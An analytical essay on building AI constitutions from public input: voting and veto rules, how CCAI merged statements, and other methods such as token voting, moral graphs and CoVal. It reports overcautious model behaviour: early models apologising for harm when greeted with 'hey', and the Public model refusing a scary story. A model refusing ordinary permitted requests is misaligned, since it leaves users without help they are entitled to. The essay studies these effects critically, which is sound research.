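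One simple approach is to accept every option that at least a certain share of voters accepts. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues prove that only threshold rules of this kind meet all four of these conditions: they treat voters alike, treat equivalent options alike, never count an extra acceptance against an option, and decide on each option independently of the others.

CCAI's cut-off of 0.723 broke the last of these conditions because it resulted from limiting the list to 95 ideas, so every popular idea that somebody added pushed another one out. To avoid this, the conveners could have fixed a required level of agreement before the vote and let the length of the list vary. Even a fixed GAC score would not fully solve the problem, because the opinion groups used to calculate it depend on votes on all the statements.

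A threshold also ignores how strongly voters oppose a rule. If 30% of voters reject it, it makes no difference whether they mildly dislike it or consider it one of the worst on the list. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues therefore add a right to block, based on the proportional veto that the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. Larger groups can block an option with a less extreme objection. For example, a group with 25% of the voters can block an option if all its members reject it and they all prefer more than 75% of the options to it.

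By itself, this veto can let through options that hardly anyone accepts, if the opponents are too divided to agree on what is better. The preferred version divides the number of people blocking an option by the number who accept it. If 20 people reject an option and 80 accept it, the ratio is 25%, so to block it the 20 have to prefer more than 75% of the options to it. If 40 reject it and 60 accept it, the ratio is 67% and the threshold falls to 33%. If more than half reject it, it always fails. This gives small groups little more power than the original veto does, while ensuring that everything accepted has majority support.

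The rules were tested on 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any of them as unacceptable. A simple majority threshold accepted at least one response that a minority was entitled to block in 50 of the cases. The original veto accepted at least one response without majority support in 52. The combined version never did either, and it accepted about as many responses as the majority threshold, so protecting minorities did not require rejecting nearly everything. But the test covered responses to specific prompts, and nobody knows how often the rules would differ for general principles.

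For a constitution, how the convener counts neutral votes could matter more than which veto rule they choose. In the 27-statement example, if being neutral about a statement counts as accepting it, the 40 voters can block all seven contested statements, and the other 20 pass because nobody opposes them. If being neutral counts as rejecting the statement, no statement passes under the same veto rule. A convener who offers a "pass" button needs to decide what it means before voting starts, and tell participants.

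These vetoes also require rankings, which CCAI did not collect. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) develops a version that needs only approvals. It gives more protection to people who approve of many options, on the grounds that someone who accepts nearly everything has a good claim to be heard about the few things they don't accept. Many of CCAI's participants would fit that description. If more than 20% of voters each approve of at least 80% of the options, the winner cannot be one that all of them reject. Picking the option with the most approvals guarantees this only for groups larger than 56%. The guarantee is for a single winner, though, and the paper shows that with several winners it can conflict with other kinds of representation.

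### Common ground or a fair share

A constitution could contain only what nearly everyone accepts, or it could give each group a share of the principles. CCAI aimed for common ground. Proportional rules were developed largely for elected bodies, and applying them to a constitution raises a problem.

A minority that wins four of the ten seats on a council can argue for its views, but the council must still vote before it acts. A principle takes effect without another vote, because training applies it to the responses that everybody receives. If 40% of participants want a chatbot to put individual liberty first and the other 60% oppose this, a proportional share of the principles for the 40% means that the 60% will use a chatbot trained partly on a rule they reject. If the 60% also get their opposing rule about the common good, the grader will judge some responses by each rule, and nobody will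 have voted for the resulting behaviour.

Restricting the constitution to common ground doesn't settle such disputes either. CCAI left out both the statement about liberty and the one about the common good, but people will still ask the model questions on which the two conflict. Its answers will depend on other parts of its training, over which the participants had no say. A common-ground constitution is therefore less neutral than it looks, because the developer still decides how the model handles the contested questions it omits.

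The case for a fair share is much stronger when a group wants something that others don't mind. Suppose 40 people want rules about how a chatbot should work with screen readers, and the other 60 have no opinion. Including those rules would do the other 60 very little harm. Yet GAC would reject them, as it rejects the minority statements in the example.

A convener could combine the two aims by accepting statements with high support in every group and letting any sufficiently large group block a statement it strongly opposes. The convener would also reserve some places and fill them with a proportional rule applied to statements that few people oppose. This would admit the screen-reader rules but not the rule about individual liberty. How many places to reserve is still a judgement, so the convener should decide before seeing the votes.

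*Living constitutions* (2026) suggests keeping disagreements in the document by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. That would be more honest than a cut-off that drops a statement with 84% support and presents one with 86% as the will of the public. But a grader can't choose between responses from the label alone, so the developer would still have to decide how to train on a contested provision, for example by teaching the model to explain both positions.

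Participants could also choose between the aims. *Beyond Preferences* recommends that developers check a constitution with the people it is meant to reflect before using it. Its experiment suggests that people may judge a constitution as a whole differently from its parts. A convener could draw up one list based on common ground and another with places reserved for minorities, then ask participants which they would prefer an AI model to follow.

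## Merging and rewording the statements, and training a model on them

The CCAI statements that passed the cut-off still overlapped heavily, and none were in the form Anthropic's training method uses. The team merged and reworded them by hand, then trained a model on the result. The published accounts don't mention a vote by the participants on the finished text.

### From statements to principles

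After the team used the number of distinct ideas to set the cut-off, three people independently removed duplicates and combined similar statements, then settled their differences by consensus. The team then reworded each resulting statement to fit the template "Choose the response that...", changing as little as possible. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

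Some merged principles stayed very close to the originals. Participants voted separately on whether the AI should avoid saying racist or sexist things, encouraging racism, and discriminating by race or sexual preference. The merged principle favours the response that does these things least. It also covers encouraging sexism, which none of the originals mentioned, but hardly anyone who agreed with them would object to the addition.

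In other cases the meaning moved. One statement asked the AI to provide "facts, and all possible solutions to questions". The team merged it with two others, about using only factual, verifiable information and about answering accurately. The resulting principle favours the response that is "most grounded in facts" and most accurate. It no longer mentions verifiability or giving all the solutions. If someone asks how to stop a tap leaking, the original statement calls for every method that might work, while one correct method would satisfy the principle. (A separate principle, about acknowledging more than one correct answer, keeps part of the lost idea.)

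In both examples, the rewording also turned a rule into a comparison. "Should not" forbids something, whereas "least" only has the grader pick the milder of two responses, even if both are bad. Huang and colleagues considered leaving every statement as it was and asking the grader which response was most consistent with it. This would have avoided most of the editing, but they preferred a style they knew worked in training. Keeping the original wording would not have restored the prohibitions, because the training method always compares two responses.

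The template causes another problem when a statement is about the AI itself rather than its responses. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, used a language model to reword 185 rules, some of them from CCAI's participants. They checked the results by hand and found that 88.5% needed no correction. One that needed correction was "Choose the response that seems like a friend", because the original rule was about the assistant seeming like a friend.

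CCAI's hand-written principles contain similar slips. One favours the response with "the least jealousy towards humans", and another the one that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Whoever proposed the second presumably wanted an AI that improves, but a grader can only reward text that gives the impression of improvement. When Huang and colleagues asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it said that it learned continuously and became smarter with more data. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution answered, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences.

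A merged principle can also have less support than the statements it combines. If 85% of participants agree with each of three statements, the share who agree with all three could be anywhere from 55% to 85%. It will be close to 85% if the statements are nearly identical, but may be much lower if they express different ideas. One CCAI principle, for example, covers the common good, peaceful dialogue and flourishing communities.

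The table that documents the merges contains errors, which makes them harder to check. Next to the principle about accepting all types of people, it lists two statements about asking users for clarification. The labels for the statements on honesty go up to 13, but the table lists only 12. A convener should publish the original statements behind each principle, with their scores, and ask participants to vote on any principle that combines several ideas.

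### Merging as a weighting decision

Training on a constitution usually involves drawing a principle at random for each comparison, as Kyrychenko and colleagues did. An idea in three principles therefore has about three times as much influence as an idea in one.

Huang and colleagues merged duplicates to prevent this and, as with the cut-off, to keep the constitution about as long as Anthropic's. Participants may have submitted similar ideas only because Polis had not shown them the earlier versions, and the team didn't want that chance to determine how much weight an idea received. In Anthropic's announcement, however, they acknowledge that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that they are not sure they made the right choice.

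The effect can be estimated from the published merges. Going by the labels, 72 statements became 34 principles. If the other 41 principles each came from one statement, the constitution draws on about 113 statements. The table compares the share of random draws that several topics would get with and without merging.

| Topic | Statements | Principles | Share without merging | Share after merging |
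|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and accuracy | 13 | 8 | 11.5% | 10.7% |
| Objectivity | 10 | 4 | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Benefiting humans | 6 | 2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Accessibility for disabled people | 3 | 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Creativity | 1 | 1 | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Merging halved the weight of accessibility and raised the weight of creativity by half, although nobody had voted on how much either should count. Keeping the duplicates would not have been neutral either, because the number of near-copies depends on how many people wrote one and how many CIP had already removed, so it is a poor measure of how much participants cared.

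Equal weights for the merged principles don't reflect the votes either. A principle that scored 0.96 counts as much as one that scored 0.73, and the principle favouring the "more convenient" response counts as much as the one about discouraging self-harm. The merging was also incomplete, since Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* still has two principles about boundaries, two about misinformation and three about hate. A convener who wants to control the weights would do better to set them openly, for example by asking participants to divide 100 points among the topics.

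### Conflicts between principles

CCAI left conflicts between principles to the model, and the grader applies only one principle at a time.

Suppose a user asks for a scary story, and the two candidate responses are a good ghost story and a polite refusal. A grader applying "most creative" will probably choose the story, while one applying "least scary" will choose the refusal. The preference model learns from a mixture of such choices, so the outcome depends partly on how many principles favoring each response remained after merging. When the team asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, which has no principle about scariness, told one. Participants who voted for an AI that isn't scary may not have meant that it should refuse to tell scary stories.

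The developers, not the participants, decided how much weight to give harmlessness data when training the preference model. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could respond to "hey" by apologising for harmful behaviour. The team traced this to the large share of harmlessness data and reduced its weight until human evaluations showed a better balance. This weight probably affected everyday conversations more than any single principle did.

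The choice of training prompts also affects what a model learns. Comparing two responses teaches it little about accessibility if neither response relates to accessibility. The team used the same prompts for both constitutions and later called this "likely a mistake", since some public principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

More recent work suggests that whether the training examples cover a principle can make a large difference to how well a model follows it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents about a charter with seven clauses, then fine-tuned them on examples that covered only five. The models followed those five clauses fully, but so did models that had never seen the charter documents. On the other two clauses, the documents raised adherence from 19% to 53% in one model but only from 26% to 37% in another. The training method differs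 from CCAI's, but the result gives conveners reason not to assume that a model will follow a principle just because it is in the constitution.

### What the comparison found

Anthropic trained the Public model and the Standard model, which used Anthropic's in-house constitution, with the same human feedback data, number of training steps and random seeds, so that only the constitution differed. The results are from 2023 and from small models that are far behind current ones.

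The researchers estimated the overlap between the two constitutions at about 50% by manually summarising each principle in one or two words, looking for matches and discussing borderline cases. This measures which concepts appear in both lists, but not how much weight each list gives them. For example, the last 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles, about a quarter, mostly concern an AI's own goals, desires and power or its danger to humanity. Only about four of the 75 public principles concern these topics.

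| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge and language understanding) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| BBQ (social bias) | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine categories |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Rating labelled "harmfulness" | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

BBQ tests whether a model's answers follow stereotypes when the context doesn't settle the question. The Public model improved most on disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about accessibility may explain the improvement on disability. The emphasis on impartiality may also have helped, because a model that declines to guess will avoid many stereotyped answers. However, the team reports only one model per constitution, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training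 runs. The two lists also differed in length, topics and tone, so the improvement doesn't show that public input reduces bias in general.

The last two rows are Elo ratings from people's comparisons of the models' responses, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The helpfulness ratings are practically the same. The other result is hard to interpret because the paper's wording is inconsistent. The results table labels the row "harmfulness", which would make the Standard model more harmful. In the text, the same scores are called "harmlessness", the difference is described as only just statistically significant, and the conclusion is that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. The abstract calls the models equivalent, and Anthropic's announcement reports no significant differences.

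Raters most likely found the Standard model slightly more harmless. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the practical difference is small whichever label is right.

The team also compared how the models and Americans of different political views answered opinion surveys. The Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model refused more often to give political opinions. This doesn't necessarily mean the public constitution failed, since people can hold strong opinions and still want a chatbot to stay out of politics.

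The team acknowledges that none of these tests measures whether the Public model follows its constitution. The team's examples are only suggestive, because two of the authors wrote prompts to draw out differences. In one, they asked whether the model agreed with the principle against giving information without high confidence in it. The Public model agreed that accuracy mattered, but added that withholding information merely because of lower confidence could limit transparency. The team counts this as agreement with the principle, although the second half of the answer is an argument against it.

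### Would a different list have changed the model?

CCAI compared a public constitution with a company's. Measuring how much the aggregation procedure affects behaviour would require building a second constitution from the same votes using a different rule and training a model on it, which no published study has done. The entry for an assistant called "Original CCAI" in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* describes only the participants, not how the constitution was built or whether anyone trained a model on it. *Living constitutions*, from November 2026, tests its own process in simulations and leaves repeated training runs to future work.

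The CCAI results give some reason to expect small differences on broad tests. Models trained on two constitutions that shared only about half their concepts scored nearly the same on most measures, and two lists drawn from the same votes would probably overlap more. But a single principle can matter a great deal for particular requests, as "least scary" apparently did for ghost stories.

*C3AI* comes closest to a direct test. Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned one small model, based on Llama-3-8B, on all 58 of Anthropic's principles and another on only 15. They chose the 15 with a statistical method that groups principles that tend to favour the same responses, then keeps the least redundant and most stable principles. A separate copy of Llama then compared each model's responses to 300 prompts with those of the original model, using one principle at a time.

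| Principle | Win rate, 58 principles | Win rate, 15 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Caution about medical advice* | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Respect for human rights* | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Friendliness* | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| All 58 principles | 45.5% | 45.9% |

(An asterisk marks principles that were not among the 15.)

Dropping a principle made little difference to how well the model followed it. The paper publishes results for the ten principles with the highest win rates and the ten with the lowest. Eleven of these 20 were missing from the shorter list. On each of the eleven, the two models were within four points of each other, a difference that could easily be chance with 300 prompts. This is mildly reassuring about merging, since the remaining principles seem to have made up for the dropped ones.

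The two models differed noticeably on one safety measure, resistance to attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. The model trained on the shorter list scored 67.9%, and the other scored 58.0%. Their other scores differed by three points or less.

A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the original model, so both trained models did slightly worse than the original on average, judged by the constitution's own principles. They tended to do better on principles that discourage specific behaviour and worse on positive, abstract ones. That could be a problem for CCAI's public constitution, more than half of which encourages desirable qualities. However, Kyrychenko and colleagues trained and tested the models on prompts about harm, where a cautious refusal may look safe but unfriendly. They also used Anthropic's constitution, a simpler training method and a small model as the judge.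 The study therefore shows that including a principle doesn't guarantee a model will follow it, but it doesn't show which of CCAI's principles the Public model followed.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, published in June 2026, starts instead with people's choices between pairs of AI responses. The researchers used language models to propose principles that might explain those choices, then tested how well a list of 30 principles predicted choices that had not been used to build it. They used both selection methods already described, picking principles individually or for how well the whole list performed.

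The lists looked different, but a language model using them predicted about equally well. Its accuracy was 64.1% with the first method and 64.5% with the second, compared with 50% for guessing. With an improved way of writing principles, the figures were 66.4% and 66.0%. Lists can also differ because different models proposed the principles. On one dataset, a list that emphasised empathy and relationships reached 65.7%, and one with more practical advice reached 66.0%.

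Two lists with equal accuracy can still lead to different decisions. If each is right on 66% of pairs, they will favor different responses on 68% of pairs when their mistakes never overlap, and on none when their mistakes are the same. The comparison of selection methods reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the lists disagree. It does show that a convener can't tell from a good overall score which list best expresses people's reasons.

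Results also depend on which model applies the list. In this study, a language model that read the whole constitution agreed with a simple majority vote of its principles 73% of the time, which is the figure Dong and colleagues cite. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about 72% of the time on which response it favoured, while repeated runs of the same model agreed about 80% of the time. Two developers who trained on the same public constitution with different graders could therefore get different models. But the researchers did not train any models or use any public votes, so the size of that effect in an exercise like CCAI is unknown.

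The effect of a new list also depends on how the model already behaves. *MedConstBench* (2026) scored ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions. Scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, were already high and barely changed, while scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed the most. Similarly, swapping one popular principle about honesty for another might change a current model very little, while including or excluding a rule on a contested question could change it much more.

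Researchers could test the effect of a single step directly by using CCAI's published votes to build two constitutions that differ only in that step, such as how statements are scored or merged. They would train several models on each constitution, with different random seeds, and compare their responses to prompts on which the two constitutions favour different responses. If models trained on different constitutions differed no more than models trained on the same one, the choice between those two procedures would have made no measurable difference to behaviour on those prompts.

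## Asking for something other than votes on rules

CCAI's votes show how many people accept a rule, but not how strongly they feel about it, when they would make an exception, or which of two popular rules should take priority if they conflict. In other exercises, people have given policy clauses, tokens, personal values or rankings of finished responses. Each kind of answer can be used to count some things but not others.

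### The Democratic Inputs grants

Nearly 1,000 teams applied for OpenAI's ten grants. In its call for applications, OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and transparently decide on an outcome. It favoured methods that could run online with many people, and accepted that these might lack some of the benefits of meeting in person.

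Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, examined the ten teams' reports, contacted every team and heard back from six. They admired the variety of techniques but found the projects' basic approach very similar. Almost all collected statements from a sample of people, had them vote on the statements, and used mathematics to look for consensus. Moats and Ganguly think this is probably because the call both required methods that scale and sketched a hypothetical system based on Polis. They question six assumptions behind the call, including two that bear directly on public constitutions: that the aim is to extract abstract principles, and that people should agree on them.

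Some teams didn't ask for votes on rules. One at the University of Washington collected example cases instead of principles, and the Ubuntu-AI team designed an image generator that would credit and pay the African artists whose work trained it. The four methods below are closer to a public constitution, but they count different things.

### Policy clauses and a final vote

The Collective Dialogues team wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, ran the process once for each topic. Each run involved at least 1,500 Americans, took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. It had five steps:

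1. Between 250 and 300 people learn about the topic on Remesh, write answers to open questions and vote on one another's answers. Software predicts the missing votes.
2. GPT-4 turns the answers with the best support across groups into 30 to 40 clauses, and the organisers choose 7 to 15 of them.
3. Experts suggest improvements.
4. Another 250 to 300 people comment on the draft, and the organisers revise it.
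5. A new sample of 1,000 people votes on each clause and on the whole policy.

Step 2 groups people by age, gender, religion, race and party, and scores each answer by its agreement rate in the group that agrees with it least. To score a clause, the software takes the answer that best justifies it and multiplies that answer's score by an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the answer justifies the clause. If the answer has 60% agreement in its least supportive group and the estimate is 0.8, the clause scores 0.48.

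The table shows the percentage of people who supported each finished policy.

| Policy | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Least supportive demographic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75 | 78 | 72 | 74 | 70 |
| Wars and conflicts | 81 | 85 | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| Vaccine information | 78 | 87 | 76 | 72 | 72 |

Each policy, even the one on vaccines, had the support of at least 72% of each party. Support for single clauses ranged from 63% to 95% among the public as a whole, and the team didn't publish it by party. One of the least popular clauses, with 64%, ranked medical sources by how trustworthy they are. The organisers had added it to the medical policy because doctors advised them to. People can support a policy while disliking parts of it, so a convener needs votes on both the whole policy and its individual clauses.

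A screenshot from the vaccine dialogue shows how much the scoring rule can matter. It lists 11 answers, all with 55% agreement overall, so a simple count can't separate them. One wanted the AI to give people all the available information and refer them to the CDC, the US public health agency. Only 46% of the youngest age group agreed with it. Another answer said that people should not take the vaccine until there had been proper human studies. It had at least 51% agreement in every age, religion and gender group shown, so the lowest-group rule would rank it higher. (Adding political parties could change the order.)

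Konya and colleagues also propose a formula that includes both rules as special cases. It is a weighted average of the groups' agreement rates, in which each group's weight is

e^(α(b − a)) × s^β

Here a is the group's own agreement rate, b is the rate in the least supportive group, and s is the group's share of the population. The result is overall agreement when α is 0 and β is 1, and the lowest group's rate when β is 0 and α is very large. The three age groups' agreement with the CDC answer was 46%, 56% and 63%. With α at 10 and β at 0, that answer scores 50%, about halfway between overall agreement and the lowest group's rate. The team leaves open which setting is best and thinks it may vary by situation.

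The choice of groups can matter more than the formula. In the final vote on medical advice, 87% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI supported the policy, compared with 54% of those who were more concerned than excited. If the team had also grouped people by attitude to AI, the lowest support in any group would have been 54% instead of 70%. People who were more concerned than excited made up 26% of the sample but 52% of the public in a Pew Research Center survey. Reweighting the sample to match that survey would lower overall support from 75% to about 66%.

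OpenAI's review, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), reports that every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who strongly opposed any restriction on what AI assistants could answer. Majority voting produced results they strongly disagreed with. If such people are spread evenly across ages, religions and parties, the lowest-group rule will overlook them too.

### Voting tokens

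In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues wanted to measure how much people cared. They asked people in the Global South and people with visual impairments in the United States how an image generator should respond to "A nurse helping a CEO". Such a prompt often produces a female nurse and a male CEO. Participants discussed the problem with a chatbot and with one another, then divided voting tokens among four options. The model could stay as it was, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or rely on specific tags in the request.

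The team compared two ways of counting the tokens. In weighted voting, which it also calls ranked voting, each token counts as one vote. In quadratic voting, the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens, so 4 tokens count as 2 votes and 100 tokens count as 10.

Suppose ten people have 100 tokens each. Four put all their tokens on option A. The other six prefer option B, but each puts only 49 tokens on it and divides the rest between two other options.

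| Counting rule | Option A | Option B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each for the favourite | 4 | 6 | B |
| Weighted voting | 4 × 100 = 400 | 6 × 49 = 294 | A |
| Quadratic voting | 4 × 10 = 40 | 6 × 7 = 42 | B |

If the six care less about B and give it only 36 tokens each, its quadratic total falls to 36 and A wins, although most people still prefer B. Quadratic voting therefore lets a determined minority defeat a lukewarm majority, but not as easily as weighted voting does. Sharma and colleagues present quadratic voting as a way for minorities to influence issues they care about. This is true compared with one vote each, but compared with weighted voting, the alternative in their experiment, it reduces the influence of people who put everything on one option.

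The team also varied how many tokens people had. In some set-ups everyone had the same number, while in others 20% of the people held 80% of the tokens. In their grant report, the researchers write that different set-ups led to different winning options. A later paper, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, gives the average share of tokens each option received from 177 participants. In the Global South, tracking preferences had the largest average share in all four set-ups, at 30% to 34%. Tags came second under quadratic voting, and additional user information came second under weighted voting. Among blind participants in the United States, tags led in three set-ups and tracking preferences in the fourth. (An option can win the vote without the largest average share, because quadratic voting takes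 square roots and some people have more tokens than others.)

These differences are weak evidence about the counting rules, because each set-up had different participants, and only 18 to 27 of them in each round. The voting rule had a statistically significant effect on how people divided their tokens among participants in the Global South, but not among the blind participants. The distribution of tokens had no significant effect in either group.

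Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) got a more stable result with another question. *Aligning AI with Public Values* asked 114 Americans how a model should improve its interpretation of a video of a presidential debate. In all four set-ups, providing more specific facts received the largest average share (33% to 43%) and analysing the speakers' emotions came second. The researchers conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but the significant effects they report for these methods are on how participants judged the process.

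In the image-generator experiments, participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic set-up. That is a reason for a convener to consider it, since people are more likely to accept a result if they think the method is fair. But their rating doesn't show that square roots measure strength of feeling correctly. People also have to divide their tokens among the four options, so someone who cares a lot about all of them will look the same as someone who cares little about any of them.

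### Value cards and a moral graph

Two people may both vote for honesty even though one wants a chatbot to admit how weak its evidence is and the other wants it to choose words that nobody could misunderstand. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that votes on short statements hide such differences. Their project, Democratic Fine-Tuning, recorded people's values in more detail.

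The 500 American participants each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking which weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to when answering. It then summarised each person's answers on a "value card", which the person could edit. One card for the abortion question described encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda.

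GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the team drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The result was a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the winning values, the team used PageRank, the method that Google originally used to rank web pages. Suppose there are arrows from values X, Y and Z to value A, and one arrow from A to value D. Counting arrows would make A the winner by three to one. In PageRank, with its usual setting, each value starts with 1 point and passes 85% of its total along its arrows:

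- X, Y and Z have 1 point each.
- A has 1 + 3 × 0.85, or 3.55 points.
- D has 1 + 0.85 × 3.55, or 4.02 points.

D wins because people judged it wiser than A, which they had judged wiser than three other values. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know and then following the chain of recommendations.

The choice of rule changed the result in their own data. For the abortion question, the value "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top under PageRank as more participants answered, but slipped slightly when the team ranked values by direct votes. It was also the most common value among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, so the researchers see its rise as a sign that PageRank brings out expertise. But this is only one value, which came up in 22% of 60 conversations, or about 13. PageRank would also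 favour a value at the end of a long chain of arrows even if no expert had proposed it.

PageRank assumes that if most people find D wiser than A, and A wiser than X, most would also find D wiser than X. Majorities aren't always this consistent, and most people could even find X wiser than D, which would form a circle. The team found only one small circle and ignored its arrows. However, 85 values can form 3,570 pairs, and 100 arrows can connect fewer than 3% of them, so circles had few chances to appear.

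The stories are a more serious problem. The team instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and acknowledges that a convincing story might sway participants. To test this, a convener could write a second story with the opposite change and show each version to half the participants. If majorities approved of both changes, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

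Participants liked the process. The team showed them their own value between one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. But they were judging only three of the 85 values, so they could not tell whether the choice of winners was fair overall.

### A few statements to represent everyone

The Generative Social Choice team, based at Harvard, tried to represent a range of opinions instead of finding one answer. Moats and Ganguly describe its output as a "slate" of opinions, which the team distilled from people's free-text answers using social choice theory. According to OpenAI, the method highlights a few key positions and finds some common ground. Its aim is close to that of the proportional rules for selecting principles, but people answer in their own words instead of voting on a fixed list.

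Suppose 100 people write about how far a chatbot should adapt to its users, and the convener wants four statements. Fifty people want it to adapt to the user's opinions, 25 want it to adapt only its tone, and 25 don't want it to adapt at all. A proportional slate would include two statements from the 50 and one from each of the smaller groups. If the convener took the four most popular statements, all four might come from the 50. With a consensus rule, the convener might choose none of the three positions and instead select "Users should be able to turn this off", which nearly everyone accepts.

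The proportional slate would describe these people's opinions best, but a developer couldn't train a model to follow all of it because its statements conflict. Someone would still have to choose between them or offer users different settings. A slate is therefore more useful as a way to find out what people think than as a finished constitution.

### Opinions that change from day to day

OpenAI reports that many of the grant teams found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". It gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of this came from people changing their minds and how much from different people answering on different days.

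In the final vote, the Collective Dialogues team asked participants whether they supported the policy, had them evaluate each clause, and then asked again. Support rose every time. A convener could therefore have reported two different levels of support for the same policy from the same people, depending on when they asked.

OpenAI suggests looking for values that are more fundamental and harder to change, or repeating the process often enough to notice real shifts. Value cards are an attempt to find such values, though these may change too. In a constitution based on votes, even small shifts could change which statements are included if many are close to the cut-off, as they were in CCAI.

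### Ranking responses instead of rules

After the grants, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its own models. In the August 2025 exercise, about 1,000 participants could compare finished responses without reading the Model Spec or thinking in general rules. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranking four responses to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI generated three of the responses to reflect different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

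To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same responses. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was especially high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

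The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and another model might read it differently. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. The model may therefore have predicted what people like even where the Spec gives little guidance. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would help test this. If participants agreed with those rankings nearly as often, the 80% would be weak evidence about the Spec itself.

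Rankings also don't show which rule to change. If someone puts a blunt response above a cautious one, they may like its honesty, its length or its opinion. OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals:

- In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. It then tested which changes made the Spec-based rankings agree more with the participants'.
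- In the other version, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether people's written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it.

The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. But a researcher can't read the answers of a much larger group as carefully.

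OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared, so its method was unlikely to propose a change that only a minority wanted. If it had instead looked for the largest differences between groups, it might have proposed different default behaviour for different users. OpenAI mentions this as a future possibility.

OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt by weighing them against the company's safety policy, its product plans and risks that the rankings couldn't show, such as the risk that a more permissive rule would enable large-scale political manipulation. They set some proposals aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI says it is less likely to change rules at the higher levels of the Spec, which take priority over other instructions.

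Participants never saw the final proposals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. They also did not discuss the questions with one another or decide the outcome, so the exercise was not a democratic process by the company's own 2023 definition. In a later account of the Model Spec, OpenAI more accurately calls collective alignment a public feedback mechanism.

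### CoVal: asking why people prefer a response

The 2025 participants also rated criteria that a response might meet, such as presenting arguments on both sides. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used these ratings to study why people preferred some responses to others. For each prompt, a participant rated six criteria from −10 to 10. A negative rating meant that the model should avoid something, and a rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants did not see. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

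The full version of CoVal keeps all of these criteria. To score a response, a convener adds up the following for every criterion that the response meets:

average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

The convener then divides the total by the highest total a response could get. With the fourth root, a criterion's weight grows slowly as more people rate it. Suppose 16 people gave one criterion an average rating of 6, while one person wrote another criterion and rated it 10. The table shows how much each criterion would contribute with different exponents.

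| Exponent | Criterion rated by 16 people | Criterion rated by its author |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average rating only) | 6 | 10 |
| 1/4 (CoVal) | 12 | 10 |
| 1/2 (square root) | 24 | 10 |
| 1 (sum of all ratings) | 96 | 10 |

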